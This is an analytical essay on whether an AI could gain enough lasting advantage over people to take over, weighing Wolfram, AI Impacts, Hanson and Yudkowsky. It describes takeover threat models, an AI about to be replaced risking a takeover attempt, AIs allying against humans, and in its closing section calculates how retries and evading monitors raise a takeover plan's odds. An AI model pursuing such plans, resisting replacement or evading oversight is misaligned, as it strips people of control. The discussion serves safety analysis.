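A small advantage might decide an election, but an AI that tried to take all power from people would need a lasting advantage over all of them, including any AI systems on their side. There are several reasons to doubt that any AI could get one. Wolfram thinks no system can be best at everything, so none can dominate the rest. AI Impacts objects that some takeover scenarios depend on forecasts no intelligence could make, and Robin Hanson expects power to stay spread across many competitors.

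### No system is best at everything

In his 2023 essay on the future of AI, Wolfram considers whether AIs could improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominates. He thinks irreducibility rules this out. He argues that for any achievement someone specifies, some other possible system exceeds it, so there will inevitably be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

For any number of steps, there is a Turing machine that runs for longer and then stops, since a machine can be designed to count to a larger number. No halting machine therefore runs the longest, provided there is no limit on a machine's size. But there are finitely many programs of any given length, so among those that eventually stop, at least one has the longest running time. That program exists, although no general method can find it. On real hardware, where program size is limited, there can therefore be a best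 system for a particular task.

The argument also has a larger gap, because an AI can win without being the best possible system. A million is larger than every number up to 100, even though there is no largest whole number. Similarly, one AI could be better than every human and every other existing AI at science, persuasion, strategy and whatever else brings power, while a better system remains possible. That better system would only help if someone built it in time. An AI also doesn't need to be best at everything, just as people largely decide where dogs and bats can live, although dogs have a keener sense of smell and bats can hunt in the dark.

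A world of many AIs with none dominant isn't necessarily safe, since species often go extinct in ecosystems that no single species dominates. *The Anti-Singularity*, an online essay, describes a future in which many AIs are each adapted to their own surroundings and people tend them like gardeners. If one starts making an unusual number of paperclips, someone investigates. The essay predicts that such systems would be less dangerous than a single superintelligence but also less predictable, because of computational irreducibility. This future is reassuring only if people can still stop an AI that misbehaves, and irreducibility doesn't imply that they can.

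Wolfram is more cautious about the near future. He writes that the ecosystem might be the inevitable final outcome but not what happens in the shorter term, and that the present tendency to centralise AI could make its behaviour less stable. He also thinks AIs might inherit from people a "drive to win", perhaps even against people, and suggests a constitution for AIs partly to counteract this. These qualifications matter more than the theorem, because even a few years of dominance by one AI could be long enough for a catastrophe.

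### Plans that need long forecasts

Chaos is a good objection to takeover stories in which an AI must predict a long chain of events. In one such story, an AI with no access to the outside world sends its user a message that slightly changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to understand, which ends with machines that can kill everyone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such arguments ridiculous, because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic, and no intelligence could predict what happened next. It adds that few people's views on AI depend on such stories.

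An AI might try to manipulate a person by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts points out that where neurons behave chaotically, small differences typically grow large in less than a second, so even an extremely accurate copy would soon stop matching the original. It infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear, though it had not yet compared this with the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved. Chaos may rule out this method, but AI can persuade people without it. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters did not involve simulating anyone's brain.

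General arguments that chaos makes AI safe tend to imply that people couldn't have done things they have in fact done. If an AI can't plan well enough to defeat humanity because plans need predictions and much of the world is chaotic, then people couldn't have planned well enough to eradicate smallpox, but they did. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to assume that people have already discovered nearly all the useful regularities in the world, leaving only chaos for a cleverer mind to work on. That is hard to reconcile with the progress people still expect in science and medicine. One would also have to rule out every way of avoiding the chaotic systems or making them more predictable.

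This reply doesn't establish how large an AI's advantage would be. The lack of evidence that people are near a ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is high, and the contests between people and AI had very different results in different fields. Heninger and Johnson, who argue that chaos imposes low ceilings on some tasks, also write that there is undoubtedly ample room to outperform humans in many others.

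Barak and Edelman supported their argument about long-range strategy with data from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They took this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. AI Impacts suggests instead that good rules of thumb for an unpredictable job can be just as hard to find, but that extra intelligence brings smaller gains there, so a chief executive might do better with more charisma and a little less intelligence. It concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than expected but is not close to zero, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete. The Swedish data cover only the human range of ability, so they are weak evidence about anything far outside it.

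### Relative and absolute advantage

Yudkowsky's case for danger requires only that an AI do better than its human opponents, who face the same computational limits. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI compared the difference between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a squirrel, and noted that chaos theory applies to both people and squirrels.

The online encyclopedia entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, from Arbital, defines this kind of superiority more exactly. An agent is efficient relative to you in some field if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong, and you can't think of a strategy that would get it more of what it wants than its own does. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be too high.

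An efficient agent can still do badly. Nobody can find a bias in the best forecast of a fair 37-pocket roulette wheel, but a bet on a single number loses 36 times out of 37 on average.

Relative advantage is enough when the result depends only on who does better. A construction company can win a contract with the best bid, even if all the bids are poor. It then has to build a bridge that stands, and being better than its rivals doesn't guarantee that it can. A takeover would involve tasks of both kinds. The AI would have to outwit people, but it would also need working machines and a supply of electricity. Suppose that a group of people would have one chance in 100,000 of taking over the world, while an AI would have one chance in 100. The AI would be 1,000 times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 99 times out of 100. People also start with an advantage, because they already run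 the world and will go on doing so if nothing changes.

However, an AI with little to lose, for example because its developers are about to replace it, might attempt a plan that will probably fail. If 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure might be lower, since early failures would warn people. But people need far more reliability than the AI does. If computational limits cut the chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 10%, that would be a great improvement, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than people accept from an aircraft.

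Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions might be decisive for an AI (*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The conquistadors also had thousands of local allies and brought smallpox, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of better technology and planning. It does show that a small force can defeat a much larger society without being able to forecast the whole campaign.

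They add that small advantages can compound quickly. If two rivals start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the first is about ten times as large after 50 years. This assumes that the slower rival never copies whatever makes the other grow faster.

An AI could also have an advantage in numbers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry about them even though each would be no better at forecasting than a skilled person on Earth, so the argument doesn't depend on superhuman foresight. The comparison doesn't show how much anyone could achieve through the internet alone.

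In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that waiting for experiments would sometimes slow down even very fast minds, but they argue that a clever planner can manage with fewer results. It could take its ten best guesses about an unknown fact and build a device that works whichever of them is right. They say engineers did something like this with GPS satellites by programming them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

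This method replaces a forecast with a more complicated design, and the complexity can grow quickly. Three unknown facts with ten guesses about each give 1,000 combinations. If separate parts of the device can deal with the three facts, 30 provisions are enough, but if the facts interact, the designer may have to prepare for all 1,000 combinations.

The Human Genome Project, which the supplement cites as evidence that people can work around slow experiments, is also a less impressive example than it first appears. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, and it finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. Better methods clearly helped, but the project still took 13 years. A delay of that kind would give people time to notice what an AI was doing.

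Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reply to anyone who finds a flaw in a takeover story. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also in the supplement, warns that a much smarter mind may see the same flaw and look for "faster, surer methods". This is right as far as it goes. If people can tell that a plan depends on an impossible forecast, a superintelligence probably can too, and it won't use that plan. But the reply assumes that a better method exists, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee one. People are vastly cleverer than the mosquitoes that carry malaria and have good reason to get rid of them, but they haven't managed it. (They have also held back from methods that would poison much else, and an AI might not be so careful.)

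### Whether power would stay spread out

Hanson doubts that one project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In a 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he imagines a company called UberTool that makes tools to help its staff make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would make anyone believe such a business plan.

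The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

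Hanson also lists conditions that affect how far a leader can get ahead. Rivals stay close when information leaks, when they share technical standards, and when they buy from one another, because a supplier gains from its customer's success. The gap widens when each win makes the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form on Earth, while competitors shared success in farming and industry much more evenly. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more in farming and industry.

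Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions matter but added that it also matters how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped people write software, but they didn't make Engelbart himself smarter. Yudkowsky also pointed out that many people can share a good design, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them.

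Whether Hanson's argument applies to AI depends on how much AIs speed up the development of better AIs, and on whether rivals can copy each improvement before the leader makes the next one.

*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that it is misleading to imagine one company developing human-level AI, even if progress is rapid. A reader of Understanding AI approvingly quotes a prediction of "a pluralistic and competitive economy" much like the present one. Both forecasts are plausible, but they are mostly about how power will be divided among companies and their AIs. People could lose their power even if no single AI gained all of it.

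Hanson's list helps explain when people would keep some power. If AIs need things that only people can supply, people gain when AIs prosper. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) predicts that general-purpose AIs will stop relying on human employers, much as modern people rarely fear rejection by foragers. If so, competition between AIs would do little to protect people.

Bayesian Investor describes Yudkowsky's view that powerful AIs would make agreements that gave each at least as much as it could expect from fighting. Ideally, they would read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared set of goals that reflected the deal. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superhuman AIs with different goals would ally against humans even without unusual methods of establishing trust.

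Irreducibility is an obstacle to agreements between AIs, because an AI, like a person, can't always work out what a program will do by reading its code. AI Impacts similarly thinks that agents that can't communicate and have to predict each other would find it harder to make deals if their behaviour depended on chaos. AIs could get around some of this by agreeing on something simple enough to check, as countries do when they let inspectors count missiles. But people could make such agreements too, so it isn't obvious that AIs would ally with one another rather than with people.

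*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives a different reason to doubt that a balance among AIs would be safe. An AI defending someone's home can't just wait for attacks, because the first one might cut off its power. To be sure of defending the home, it would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world. Equally capable AIs don't balance each other if attack is easier than defence, but they may come closer to doing so where defence is easier, as it is in a well-designed encryption system.

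### What people can foresee about AI

Computational irreducibility also makes it harder for people to keep AI safe. Wolfram argues that developers could write rules meant to stop an AI from ever doing anything bad, but nobody can guarantee what will happen once the behaviour of the AI or its environment is irreducible. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build a reducible system, which can't use the full power of computation.

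Tests cover only the cases that somebody tried, so they don't solve the problem. Wolfram gives the example of an AI in charge of important systems after an earthquake unlike any on record, and says people basically won't know what it will do until it happens. A written constitution for the AI would also have unforeseen consequences. Human legal systems deal with these by adding new laws and precedents, but an AI that simply followed its constitution could not recognise a bad result as a mistake. Wolfram concedes that nobody can prove human leaders won't do anything crazy either.

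He goes slightly too far if he means that no useful guarantee is possible. Suppose a switch cuts the power to a heater whenever the room is above 25 degrees. Even if the heater's controller runs a computation as irreducible as Rule 30, the heater will be off above that temperature. An engineer has built in a pocket of reducibility. The guarantee depends on the switch working and on the controller being unable to affect it. A similar guarantee for a very capable AI would have to cover everything the AI could influence, including the people who maintain the switch.

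An AI that wants to gain power can work around limits on prediction, because it needs only one plan that works and can choose one that avoids whatever it can't predict. But people who want to guarantee safety have to consider every plan the AI might choose. Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, but developers can't rely on foresight alone and need some way to notice and correct problems.

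Irreducibility may also make an AI more hesitant to improve itself. An AI that designs a more capable successor can't, in general, prove that the successor will share its goals. If it cares about those goals, it has some of the same reasons for caution as its human developers. People have not always acted on such reasons, and they would slow self-improvement only if the AI acted on them.

### Two plans compared

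A calculation shows how much a plan's success depends on its design. Suppose a plan has 30 stages, and every stage has to succeed.

In the first version, the planner works everything out in advance and can't intervene once the plan starts. Each of the 30 predictions has a 90% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were, so the chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. In a chaotic system the chance would be lower, because later predictions would be less reliable than earlier ones.

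In the other version, the planner observes the result of each stage and can try it up to three times. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. A stage fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens one time in 1,000. The chance that all 30 stages succeed is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. Correcting mistakes makes the plan more than 20 times as likely to succeed, even though the planner is no better at predicting any single step.

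This assumes that failed attempts do no harm. If people are watching, a failure might alert them and end the whole plan. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure ends the plan. The chance that an attempt fails but the plan can continue is f = (1 − p)(1 − d), so the chance of getting through a stage in at most three attempts is

p(1 + f + f²)

The chance of completing the plan is this number raised to the power of 30. The table compares planners whose attempts succeed 90% and 99% of the time.

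| Chance that a failure ends the plan | Plan succeeds if p is 90% | Plan succeeds if p is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 51% | 94% |
| 50% | 20% | 86% |
| 100% | 4% | 74% |

If every failure ends the plan, being able to retry doesn't help, and the weaker planner is back to 4%. Good monitoring therefore protects much more against a planner that often makes mistakes than against one that rarely does. People can also interrupt the planner's corrections. In a discussion of the article by Heninger and Johnson, one commenter pointed out that steering a chaotic system takes ongoing intervention, so a controller that loses its connection to the system also loses control of it.

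Some stages may allow only one attempt. If five of the 30 do, and failures at the other stages don't alert anyone, the 90% planner's chance of success falls from 97% to 58%. Limits on prediction matter most at these five stages. Halving the error rate there would raise the chance of success to 75%. If the planner could instead redesign three of the five to allow further attempts, the chance would rise to 79% without any improvement in prediction.
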